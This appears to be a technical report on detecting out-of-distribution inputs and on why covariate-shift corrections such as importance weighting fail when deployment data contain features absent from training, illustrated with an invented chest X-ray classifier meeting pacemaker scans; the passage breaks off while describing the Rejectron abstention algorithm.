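# Out-of-distribution detection when deployment inputs contain features absent from training data

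## What it means for a feature to be absent from training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model in use receives inputs that do not come from the distribution of its training data. This can happen because models learn from finite collections of examples and then run on inputs that nobody selected to match. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings may receive recordings with traffic in the background, and an animal classifier trained on daytime photographs may receive a picture from a night camera. If the training set included a few night pictures, the difference is only one of proportion, but the case is harder if it included none.

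In this report, a feature is a property of an input, such as a pacemaker visible on an X-ray. The literature also uses "feature" for what a network computes from the input, called a learned feature here. An absent feature is a feature, or a value of one, that appears in some deployment inputs but in no training example.

Suppose a company builds a classifier that labels chest X-rays as healthy, pneumonia or pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). All 10,000 training scans come from one hospital and one model of scanner, and none shows a pacemaker. The company then sells the classifier to a second hospital, which has a cardiac ward and a different scanner.

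In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) report a real experiment similar to this invented example. They hand-labelled half of the frontal scans in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, for visible devices. They trained networks to recognise pleural effusion on scans without any support device, then tested whether detectors flagged scans with pacemakers. The pacemaker is a withheld feature, meaning an absent feature that the experimenter deliberately removed from the training data. In the invented hospital, the feature is absent even though nobody removed it, and people may not know it is missing.

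### Five things that training data can lack

The pacemaker is a new pattern, a bright and hard-edged object where the training scans had only chest wall and lung. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, give a formal version. They describe each input by a list of attributes, and a value $v$ of an attribute $a$ is unseen when

$$p_{\text{train}}(a=v)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{test}}(a=v)>0.$$

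They call this unseen data shift, and they require the training data to contain at least two other values of the attribute. A model trained on blue and green shapes has had some chance to learn that colour does not matter, so it may cope with red ones.

The scanner fails that condition because it was constant in training. No two training images differ in scanner, so the data can't separate the scanner's effect on an image from the chest's. *RadEdit* (2023), a paper on stress-testing medical vision models, lists resolution, contrast, patient positioning and image markings among the things that change with equipment and protocol. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) introduced the field's term for this, acquisition shift.

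The distinction between a new pattern and a constant variable is not sharp, because the absence of a pacemaker was also constant in training. A pacemaker meets the condition of Wiles and colleagues only if it counts as a new value of a wider attribute, such as "implanted object", that had several values in the training scans. In practice, the two cases differ in how much of the image they affect. A pacemaker changes only one patch, while a new scanner can change every pixel.

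A new combination of features is harder to notice because each feature is familiar. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) illustrates spurious correlation with a toy training set that contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. A blue square has a known colour and a known shape, but the pair has zero probability in training. The hospital equivalent might be a scan of a child lying down, if the training set had children only standing and adults in both positions. Someone who checks the training data one feature at a time will find nothing missing. No training set can cover all combinations. Twenty yes/no features make 1,048,576 of them, and 10,000 scans can include fewer than one in a hundred. Most of the gaps are presumably harmless, which is partly why the harmful ones are hard to find.

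A variable that nobody recorded behaves differently from all of these. Suppose that a certain faint shadow means effusion with probability 0.8 in patients who have just had heart surgery and 0.2 in everyone else, and that the classifier sees the scan but not the surgical history. Writing $u$ for the unrecorded variable,

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_u P(y\mid x,u)\,P(u\mid x).$$

If 10% of the patients with this shadow at the first hospital had surgery, the probability of effusion given the scan is 0.26. At the second hospital, where 60% did, it is 0.56. The scans can be identical, so a detector that receives only the scan must give the same score at both hospitals. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) constructs a case of this kind: it leaves education out of a model's inputs, trains the model in West Virginia and evaluates it in Maryland. Such shifts are common in tabular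 data, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), and less of a concern in computer vision, where human labels stay consistent from image to image. They remain a concern in medical imaging whenever the diagnosis depends on more than the image.

Finally, the second hospital may send a scan of a collapsed lung, which is a new class. The classifier will give one of its three labels, all of which are wrong. Whether a disease counts as a new class depends on the labels the classifier was trained to give. If the company had trained it only to say "effusion" or "no effusion", a scan of a collapsed lung would have a correct label, and its unfamiliar appearance would be a new pattern, like the pacemaker.

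### Support, covariate shift and semantic shift

The training support is the set of inputs to which the training distribution gives positive probability (or positive density, for continuous data such as images). A support mismatch occurs when deployment produces inputs outside that set. Images with pacemakers, images from the new scanner and images of the child lying down are all outside it if the first hospital could never have produced them.

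Support is a property of the distribution, but a developer has only a sample, so a feature missing from the data may still be inside the support. If one scan in 10,000 at the first hospital shows a pacemaker, a random sample of 10,000 scans will still contain none about 37% of the time. Collecting more scans will eventually capture one. If the hospital sends all its cardiac patients elsewhere, pacemakers are outside the support and more scans will not help. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes the difference using limits: an ordinary sample fills the whole population domain as it grows, whereas a restricted sampling process fills only its own subset, however large the sample.

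One can also measure how much of a shift comes from missing support. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, consider features $z$ that do not determine the label, with density $p$ in training and $q$ in the test environment. They collect the values that occur in only one of the two environments into a set $\mathcal{S}$ and define diversity shift as

$$D_{\text{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{S}}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz.$$

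If 8% of the second hospital's scans show a pacemaker and the other scans match the training data, the quantity is 0.04. It reaches 1 only when the two environments share no values. It measures how often the missing values appear, not what a classifier does with them.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the standard, strict definition of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the rule that links inputs to labels, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. The unrecorded surgery does not meet this definition, because $P(y\mid x)$ rose from 0.26 to 0.56. The definition is hard to apply to pacemaker scans for a different reason. The training distribution gives them probability zero, so it does not determine a $P(y\mid x)$ for them that could stay the same in deployment. One has to assume a rule that extends beyond the training support, for instance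 that radiologists diagnose effusion by the same signs with or without a pacemaker. That assumption is sensible, but it comes from knowledge of radiology rather than from the data.

OOD papers often use "covariate shift" more loosely, for any change that leaves the correct label as it was. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, count a move from handwritten to typed characters, or from photographs to cartoons, as covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) likewise describes images whose semantics stay constant while other features change. The loose usage causes problems only when someone applies a theorem that requires the strict definition. For example, a new scanner that arrives together with more surgical patients is covariate shift in the loose sense, but such a theorem does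 not apply to it.

Semantic shift occurs when the correct label for an input is not one of the model's classes. Most of the field means this by "out-of-distribution", according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Results for one kind of novelty do not carry over to another. In *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, Techapanurak and Okatani (2021) found that detectors using Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far an input's learned features lie from those of the training data, did fairly well at spotting irrelevant images. The same detectors performed at or near chance on unseen dog breeds when the networks were trained from scratch.

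### What a detector takes in and puts out

An OOD detector takes an input, and usually also what the trained network computes from it, and returns a single numerical score. Here, a higher score means the input is more anomalous. Someone picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input whose score exceeds it. Methods differ in how they compute the score, and the remaining steps are routine enough to illustrate with nine scans.

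| Scans | Scores | Flagged at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 familiar | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 with a pacemaker | 0.35, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 3 |

The false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, here 1 in 5, or 20%. Recall is the share it flags of the inputs it should catch, here 3 in 4, or 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 catches the fourth pacemaker and raises the false positive rate to 40%.

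AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen new input gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Four pacemaker scans and five familiar ones make 20 pairs, and the pacemaker scan has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. In the CheXpert experiment of Anthony and Kamnitsas, a detector based on the classifier's own confidence reached 0.584 on unseen pacemakers with one standard network, which is not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

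Papers differ on which group they call "positive", so the same result can be reported as different numbers. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats familiar images as the positives. It reports that its method cut the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%, where this rate is the share of new images the detector accepted as familiar while accepting 95% of familiar ones. Under the definitions above, recall rose from 65.3% to 95.7% at a false positive rate of 5%.

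### New, wrong and harmful

Statisticians had studied outliers for decades, but the modern problem dates to 2016. In June of that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, called for models that often perform well on a changed distribution and can detect when they perform badly. One worry was that a model might give a wrong medical diagnosis so confidently that nobody would send the case to a human. In October, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A classifier computes a logit, an unnormalised score, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. They used the largest probability as a sign that an input was familiar. This probability was a poor measure of confidence, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an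 average top probability of 91%. But real digits tended to score even higher, and the AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.90. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

Hendrycks and Gimpel posed two problems: whether an input comes from a different distribution, and whether the classifier gets it wrong. Much later work treats an answer to the first as an answer to the second, although an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is certain to be misclassified only if it belongs to a new class. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) object to this substitution in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* and give a persuasive example. They brightened the test photographs of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%,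 then 55.2%, then 37.9% as the brightening increased. If the mildest brightening counts as OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects every one of those images, though the network classifies four-fifths of them correctly. The detector also accepts all the originals, including the 6.3% that the network gets wrong.

A pacemaker can be absent from the training data and still make no difference to the diagnosis. When a model correctly handles an input containing such a feature, this is a case of benign novelty. To find out how often an unfamiliar object does change the diagnosis, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasounds without written annotations. They then took 478 images that did contain these artefacts, covered each artefact with pixels from the same image, and compared the diagnoses before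 and after. The covered image only approximates the one that would have existed without the artefact. Some diagnoses changed, and a few were correct only when the artefact was visible.

They also scored each detector twice, once for finding new images and once for finding wrong diagnoses. On the ultrasounds, with one of their two networks, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.771 for new images and 0.527 for wrong diagnoses. The largest softmax probability scored 0.558 and 0.663. A hospital that chose between the two by how well they find new images would pick the Mahalanobis detector, which is good at detecting annotations but little better than chance at detecting wrong diagnoses.

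A pacemaker can also cause errors. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) describes a radiograph in which the pacemaker's metal housing lies over the upper left lung, and a model attended to it as if it were a lesion. This single example shows that the error can happen, but not how often it does.

Harm depends on factors outside the classifier. A false "healthy" does little harm if a radiologist reads the scan an hour later, but may do a great deal if it sends the patient home. Flags can also do harm, since every familiar scan that the detector sends for review takes a radiologist's time from another patient. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which concerns far larger stakes, makes the general point that a difference in distribution does not by itself establish failure, and that risk need not rise steadily with some unspecified distance between distributions. Determining whether the detector makes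 patients at the second hospital safer would require a record of what happened to those whose scans it flagged and those whose scans it let through, because neither of the two AUROCs measures patient outcomes.

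## Why covariate-shift corrections fail outside the training support

The usual correction for covariate shift is importance weighting. If some kind of input is more common in deployment than in training, the developer gives each training example of that kind more weight. The method goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

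Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of inputs in training and in deployment, and let $\ell(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss on input $x$. Under strict covariate shift, $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in both places, so $\ell(x)$ is too. The deployment risk, which is the average loss in deployment, is then

$$R_q=\int q(x)\,\ell(x)\,dx=\int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\,dx .$$

The right-hand side is an average over training inputs, each with weight $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. A developer can therefore estimate the deployment risk from labelled training examples, using unlabelled deployment inputs to estimate the weights. Suppose children make up 10% of the scans at the first hospital and 40% at the second. The classifier errs on 6% of children and 1% of adults, so its error at the first hospital is 1.5%. Children get a weight of 4 and adults a weight of 2/3, and the weighted error is 3%, which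 matches the classifier's error at the second hospital.

The second equality multiplies and divides by $p(x)$, so it needs $p(x)>0$ wherever $q(x)>0$. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, state this as the condition for the method's guarantee. If it fails, the weighted training average equals

$$\int_{p(x)>0} q(x)\,\ell(x)\,dx \;=\; R_q-\int_{p(x)=0} q(x)\,\ell(x)\,dx .$$

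The last integral is the loss on inputs outside the training support. No training example lies there, so no reweighting of the training data can estimate that loss.

### What reweighting gives for pacemakers

Suppose 10% of the second hospital's scans show a pacemaker, no training scan did, and the classifier's error on all other scans is 2%. If its error on pacemaker scans is $e$, its deployment error is

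$$0.9\times 2\%+0.1\times e .$$

The training data don't restrict $e$, the classifier's error rate on pacemaker scans, so it could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the deployment error could be anything from 1.8% to 11.8%. Importance weighting gives scans without a pacemaker a weight of 0.9 and returns 1.8%, which is correct only if the classifier never errs on pacemaker scans. A common variant rescales the weights to average 1 and returns 2%, which is correct only if the classifier errs equally often on scans with and without a pacemaker.

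More scans from the first hospital would make the 2% estimate more precise, but the interval would stay ten points wide because its width is the share of deployment scans outside the training support. Unlabelled scans from the second hospital can show that this share is 10% rather than 30%, provided someone recognises the pacemakers in them, but they can't narrow the range for $e$ without a further assumption.

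The correction also works badly if pacemakers were present in training but rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 training scans showed one. Each of the 10 then has a weight of $0.10/0.001=100$, while every other scan has a weight of about 0.9. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an estimate of roughly the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{108{,}108}\approx 925 .$$

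Even an effective sample size of 925 overstates the evidence, because all the information about pacemakers comes from 10 scans. A single error among them raises the estimated deployment error by one percentage point. If the classifier gets all 10 right, its true error rate on pacemaker scans could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

| Pacemaker scans among 10,000 in training | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
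|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 100 | 925 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99 |
| 0 | none | 10,000 |

In the last row, the sample contains no pacemaker scans, so all the observed weights are equal and the effective sample size returns to 10,000, even though the data contain no information about pacemakers. A developer who relies on this diagnostic would see a warning when the sample has 10 pacemaker scans but not when it has none.

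Liu and Ziebart describe the same instability in general terms. One or a few examples can dominate the weighted average, and the known finite-sample guarantees require the average squared weight, $\mathbb{E}_p[w(x)^2]$, to be finite, a requirement they say often fails in practice. With 10 pacemaker scans, the average squared weight is 10.8, and dividing 10,000 by 10.8 gives the 925 again.

### Four ways the supports can differ

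*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) sorts distribution shifts by how the training and deployment supports overlap. It defines support over input-label pairs, so a new class such as collapsed lung also widens the deployment support.

| Relation of the supports | Example at the second hospital | Weighted training risk |
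|---|---|---|
| They match | The same kinds of scan in other proportions | Equals deployment risk |
| Training is wider | No children | Equals deployment risk |
| Deployment is wider | Pacemakers as well | Too low |
| They partly overlap | Pacemakers, but no children | Too low |

When some deployment inputs fall outside the training support, the weighted risk is wrong for every classifier if the loss is always positive, as cross-entropy is. With the plain error rate, the weighted risk can be right only if the classifier makes no mistakes outside the training support.

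A classifier trained on an underestimated risk can be good or bad, as Fang and colleagues showed with two toy problems. In both, the training data are 200 points from two squares, one above the other, with red points in the upper square and blue points in the lower. Deployment adds two squares on the right. These repeat the colours on the left in the first problem and reverse them in the second, where the four squares form a checkerboard. Both problems have the same training distribution and the same correct weight, 1/2 for every training point. A neural network trained with importance weighting did very well on the first problem, but on the checkerboard it did worse than a network trained on only four labelled points, one from each square. According to their analysis, its accuracy on the checkerboard is 50% if it extends its boundary to the right as a straight line.

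### Why data cannot show that the label rule stayed the same

The two problems differ only in the rule that links inputs to labels on the right-hand side, where there are no training data. The training distribution does not determine a rule there, just as it does not for pacemaker scans. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, derive this from the definition of conditional probability. A function $P(y\mid x)$ is the conditional probability of label $y$ if, for every set $B$ of inputs,

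$$P(Y=y,\;X\in B)=\int_B P(y\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx .$$

Where $p(x)=0$, the integrand is zero whatever value $P(y\mid x)$ takes. So a rule that labels every pacemaker scan as an effusion and a rule that labels none of them as one satisfy the definition equally well, provided they agree on all other scans.

This is a problem for any theory that measures how much the label rule changed. A common measure averages the difference between the training rule $f_S$ and the deployment rule $f_T$ over deployment inputs, $\mathbb{E}_q\,|f_S(x)-f_T(x)|$. Suppose the two hospitals agree on every scan without a pacemaker. The measure then equals 0.1 times the average disagreement on pacemaker scans, and it can take any value from 0 to 0.1 depending on how one defines $f_S$ on those scans. Labelling pacemaker scans at the second hospital would reveal $f_T$, but there would still be no $f_S$ to compare it with.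 Data from the two hospitals therefore can neither confirm nor refute that the label rule stayed the same for these scans. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) restates the argument as a lemma and concludes that an earlier error bound containing this term is loose and impossible to estimate under support mismatch.

Chen and Xia replace the measure with one that stays defined outside the training support. They use optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement, to pair each deployment input with similar training inputs, and then compare the labels within each pair. A chest scan showing a pacemaker, for example, might be paired with a similar scan without one. This measures whether the pacemaker scan has the same diagnosis as the most similar training scans. That is a different question from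 whether the rule for pacemaker scans changed, and it is easier to answer.

### Assumptions that restore a conclusion

Shrinking the interval of 1.8% to 11.8% takes either an assumption about pacemaker scans or labels for some of them.

Smoothness is the assumption that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Chen and Xia use it to bound the deployment error $\epsilon_T$ of a classifier $h$ by its training-distribution error $\epsilon_S$:

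$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)+L_hL'_\ell\,S_{\text{cov}}+L_\ell\,S_{\text{label}} .$$

$S_{\text{cov}}$ is the average distance between paired inputs, and $S_{\text{label}}$ is the average difference between their labels. $L_h$ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the input. $L_\ell$ limits how fast the loss can change with the label, and $L'_\ell$ limits how fast it can change with the output.

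In this example, error is the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the true label, so both loss constants are 1. Suppose the average error in training was 2%, each pacemaker scan has the same diagnosis as its familiar partner, and a pacemaker can move the classifier's output by at most 0.3. Because pacemakers appear in 10% of scans, they add at most 3 percentage points to the average error, and the deployment error is at most 5%.

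That is an improvement on 11.8%, but the 0.3 needs to be justified. A pacemaker replaces a whole patch of pixels, and Chen and Xia acknowledge that such limits are hard to calculate for large modern networks. They instead apply the bound to the network's last layer, which makes distances depend on the learned representation. The bound also depends on the choice of loss. For cross-entropy with outputs kept between 0.01 and 0.99, $L'_\ell$ is 100. Moving the output by 0.05 then adds up to 5 to the bound for that scan, which is more than the largest possible loss of about 4.6.

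Their tests of how well the bound follows actual errors are encouraging. They trained a small network on 60 families of enzymes to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state, then tested it on 120 other families. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the real errors. On images in several visual styles, the bound was looser but still moved with the error. However, estimating $S_{\text{label}}$ requires labelled examples from deployment, and anyone who has those could measure the deployment error directly. The estimate is more useful for finding how much of an error comes from changed inputs and how much from changed labels.

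Restricting the function class is another way to extrapolate beyond the training support. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains why a correctly specified model, one whose function class includes the true $P(y\mid x)$, doesn't need importance weights. The true parameters minimize expected log-loss at every input, so they also minimize it over any input distribution. If unweighted training recovers them, the model is also optimal for the deployment distribution.

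If no training scan contains a pacemaker, the training data cannot determine how a model should respond to one. For example, a logistic regression might use a list of measurements from each scan, including one that is 1 if a pacemaker is present and 0 otherwise. That entry is 0 in every training example, so its coefficient always multiplies zero and any value fits the data equally well. The developer can drop the entry, which assumes that pacemakers make no difference, or set the coefficient from outside knowledge, but the training scans cannot show whether either choice is right. A deep network makes this choice implicitly, in ways that a later section examines.

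Invariance is the assumption that some relationship holds with or without the new feature. For the hospital, the assumption might be that the appearance of the lungs predicts effusion in the same way whether or not the patient has a pacemaker. This extends the label rule to pacemaker scans, as long as the device doesn't cover the relevant signs. The assumption could be false, since people with pacemakers often have other heart disease, and an ambiguous shadow may be more likely to indicate effusion in them. Even if it is true, it determines only the correct diagnosis. The classifier receives the whole image and may respond to the device, so bounding its error also requires assuming that its output depends only on the lungs.

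Liu and Ziebart offer a way to assume less. Their starting point is a classifier that minimises its log-loss in deployment against an imaginary adversary, who may choose any labels consistent with statistics of the training data. The resulting prediction has the form

$$\hat P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\right),$$

where $\phi$ lists the statistics and $\theta$ their fitted weights. On a pacemaker scan, $p(x)=0$, the exponent vanishes, and the classifier gives each of the three diagnoses a probability of 1/3. Its log-loss there is $\log 3\approx 1.10$ whichever of the three is correct, so the hospital has a guarantee that needs no assumption about how pacemakers relate to diagnoses. It pays for the guarantee with predictions that are useless for those patients. (Sending such scans to a radiologist is the more practical version, and the next section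 deals with classifiers that may abstain.)

Liu and Ziebart consider the method too cautious for high-dimensional inputs, because much of the input space lacks training support and the predictions there become nearly uniform. They let the user specify which groups of features should generalise, and how far. In a small simulated example, log-loss improved when the assumed generalisation extended part of the way from the training distribution to the deployment distribution, but worsened when it extended all the way, which is equivalent to importance weighting.

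Labelled deployment data replace assumptions with evidence. The generalised importance weighting of Fang and colleagues splits the deployment risk into two parts:

$$R_q=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[w(x,y)\,\ell\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\ell] .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of deployment data inside the training support, and $w$ is the ratio of the deployment density within that region to the training density. The second expectation is an unweighted average over labelled deployment examples outside the support. For the hospital, the first term is still $0.9\times2\%=1.8\%$. Suppose radiologists label 50 pacemaker scans not used in training, and the classifier gets 5 wrong. The estimated deployment error is then 2.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.2% to 3.9%. The 50 labels narrow the interval from ten percentage points to less than two, but finding 50 pacemaker scans by random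 sampling would require checking about 500 scans.

Fang and colleagues use the formula to train classifiers, and modest amounts of deployment data were enough to help. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits, then tested it on all ten digits. The training set contained only 0 to 3, but the network also had two labelled examples of each digit from the deployment distribution. In another experiment, the training digits were all red and the test digits were red, green or blue. Their method generally beat ordinary importance weighting and several alternatives.

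To use the labelled examples, the method must first separate those outside the training support from those inside it. It does this with a one-class support vector machine, which is trained on the network's learned features and draws a boundary around the training data. This is an OOD detector, so the correction depends on it detecting pacemakers. When Fang and colleagues deliberately introduced mistakes into the split, classing outside examples as inside did more damage than the reverse, because that mistake turns the method back into ordinary importance weighting.

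### Variables that the training data never recorded

In the earlier surgery example, the probability that a faint shadow meant effusion was 0.26 at the first hospital and 0.56 at the second, because more of the second hospital's patients had just had heart surgery. Importance weighting fails here even if all the scans lie inside the training support, because $P(y\mid x)$ has changed and weights that depend only on the scan cannot correct for that. Whether another method can correct for it depends on which hospitals recorded the surgery.

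*Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2023) studies the case in which only the deployment site records the missing variable. In its example, one laboratory has lifestyle factors, blood tests and disease outcomes for its patients. Another has blood tests and genomic data but no outcomes, and wants to predict disease from the variables it has. This problem can arise even if both laboratories draw patients from the same population.

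The laboratories' predictions have to agree once each is averaged over the variable that the other lacks. Guo and colleagues prove that this constraint alone does not determine the second laboratory's predictor. In the surgery example, if 10% of patients with the shadow had surgery, the probabilities of effusion with and without surgery, $a$ and $b$, must satisfy $0.1a+0.9b=0.26$. The true values, 0.8 and 0.2, satisfy this equation, but so do 0.26 and 0.26, which would make surgery irrelevant.

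Their way out is to look at the first site's prediction errors. A variable that affects the outcome but goes unrecorded acts like noise, and it leaves a trace in the distribution of the residuals. Suppose the outcome is the volume of fluid, surgery adds 2 units to it, and everything else unpredictable is symmetric noise. The variance of the residuals mixes the effect of surgery with the noise, so it can't isolate either. Symmetric noise contributes nothing to the average cubed residual, however, which leaves

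$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f_S)^3\big]=2^3\times\mathbb{E}\big[(U-\bar U)^3\big]=8\times0.072=0.576,$$

where $f_S$ is the first site's prediction, $U$ is 1 for patients who had surgery, and $\bar U=0.1$ is its mean. The second site can calculate the 0.072 from its own surgical records if the surgery rate is the same. Dividing by it and taking the cube root recovers the effect of 2, though the second site has never seen an outcome.

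The method works only if the recorded and unrecorded causes are independent, the noise is additive, the outcome varies smoothly with the missing variable, and that variable has a skewed distribution. If the missing variable were whether a patient had surgery, and half the patients had, its average cubed deviation from the mean would be zero and the unknown would drop out of the equation.

Guo and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. For functions with interactions between variables, its mean squared error was 0.31, compared with 0.26 for a model trained with all the relevant variables and outcomes, and 0.80 for one that ignored the new variable. It also beat models trained directly on labelled deployment data when those models had fewer than about 100 examples. They don't claim to have a robust method for practical problems. The hospital's classifier could not use this method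 because it predicts a yes-or-no diagnosis. The residuals of a yes-or-no outcome are fully determined by its probability given the scan, so they contain no additional information about surgery.

More often, a variable is recorded at both sites but with different gaps. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) reports that one healthcare provider's records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, while official figures put the regional rate between 75.7% and 90.3%, because many people had been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in the patients.

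If the records distinguish "no" from "unknown", adding this distinction to the inputs can turn the problem into ordinary covariate shift. Zhou and colleagues prove that this works when the gaps occur at random or depend only on variables that are always recorded. Without the distinction, a predictor can do arbitrarily worse in deployment than one that always guesses the average outcome. In one simulation, two variables contained the same information, but one was usually missing in training and the other in deployment. A linear model's squared error was 1.26 times the variance of the outcome, compared with about 1 for guessing the average. A correction reduced the linear model's error to 0.19, and a more flexible model made of many decision trees reached 0.17 without any correction.

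The correction does not need to know how many values are missing at either site, which the data usually can't reveal. It needs only the ratio of the recording rates, and one can estimate that by comparing how often each variable is non-zero:

$$\frac{1-m_{\text{deploy}}}{1-m_{\text{train}}}=\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(\text{recorded value}\neq0)}{P_{\text{train}}(\text{recorded value}\neq0)},$$

where $m$ is the share of values that went missing. The formula breaks down when $m_{\text{train}}=1$, since it then divides by zero. This is the support condition again. If the first hospital noted surgery for even a few patients, there is something to rescale, but if it never did, there is nothing. Marking the gaps would not help in that case either, because "surgery: yes" would itself be an absent feature, as new to the model as a pacemaker.

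The corrections performed worse on real hospital records than in the simulations. Zhou and colleagues trained linear models to predict death within 48 hours at each of two hospitals, with about 3,000 and 2,700 patients, and tested them at the other. The uncorrected model's AUROC was 0.593 in one direction and 0.576 in the reverse, while the two corrections scored between 0.511 and 0.556. The hospitals probably differed in more than their record-keeping, and doctors may order tests according to how ill a patient seems, which would violate the assumption that values are missing at random.

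If neither hospital records surgery, none of these methods applies. The second hospital could still discover that 56% of its patients with the shadow have effusion, but only by checking their diagnoses.

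## Guarantees for models that may abstain

A classifier that may abstain can return no diagnosis and pass the scan to a radiologist. If it abstains on every pacemaker scan, it misdiagnoses 0.9 × 2% = 1.8% of the second hospital's scans, however pacemakers relate to disease. Without abstaining, its error could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. A proof about the abstaining classifier only has to cover the scans for which the training data determine the answer.

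It is hard to identify the scans on which a model should abstain. One simple rule is to abstain whenever two classifiers that both fit the training data disagree about an input. Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that this rule can reject every input, even when the distribution has not shifted. Suppose each candidate classifier calls at most one possible image abnormal. After 10,000 healthy training scans, any new image could still be the abnormal one, so the rule abstains on all new images. Yet a classifier that always answers "healthy" would be wrong about at most one image.

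### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, define a goal that an algorithm can reach. They call it PQ learning, after the training distribution $P$ and the deployment distribution $Q$. The algorithm receives $n$ labelled training inputs and $n$ unlabelled deployment inputs. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs to classify, and it abstains on everything outside $S$. If $f$ is the true labelling rule, the two quantities of interest are

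$$\text{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[h(x)\neq f(x)\text{ and }x\in S\big],\qquad \text{rej}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[x\notin S\big].$$

Suppose a model is trained on inputs from a distribution $P$ and tested on inputs from a distribution $Q$, and a rule $f$ gives the correct labels for both. Its rejection rate is the fraction of inputs from $P$ on which it abstains, and its error rate is the fraction of inputs from $Q$ that it labels incorrectly, not counting those on which it abstains. An algorithm PQ-learns a class $C$ of rules if, for every $f$ in $C$ and every $P$ and $Q$, the sum of these two rates is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, given enough data.

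The second quantity is the false positive rate. It may seem odd to limit rejections at the first hospital when the classifier will work at the second. But no general limit on rejections at the second hospital could hold, because if every patient there had a pacemaker, the classifier might have to reject every scan. What does hold is

$$\text{rej}_Q\le \text{rej}_P+|P-Q|_{TV},$$

where the last term is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If 10% of the second hospital's scans show a pacemaker and the rest match the training scans, the distance is 0.1. The classifier then abstains on at most 10% of scans plus the false positive rate. If the new scanner also leaves a trace on every image, the distance is 1 and the inequality permits rejecting everything.

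PQ learning assumes nothing about $Q$, but it makes two assumptions about labels. The same rule $f$ must apply at both hospitals, including to pacemaker scans, and $f$ must belong to a class of limited complexity. The measure of complexity is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For linear rules over nine measurements, $d$ is 10. The surgery example violates the first assumption because identical scans had different chances of effusion at the two hospitals.

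### Rejecting inputs by disagreement

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, handles two labels, so take the simpler task of telling effusion from no effusion.

1. Train $h$ on the labelled scans, and start by accepting every input.
2. Among the rules in $C$ that agree with $h$ on every training scan, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most accepted deployment scans.
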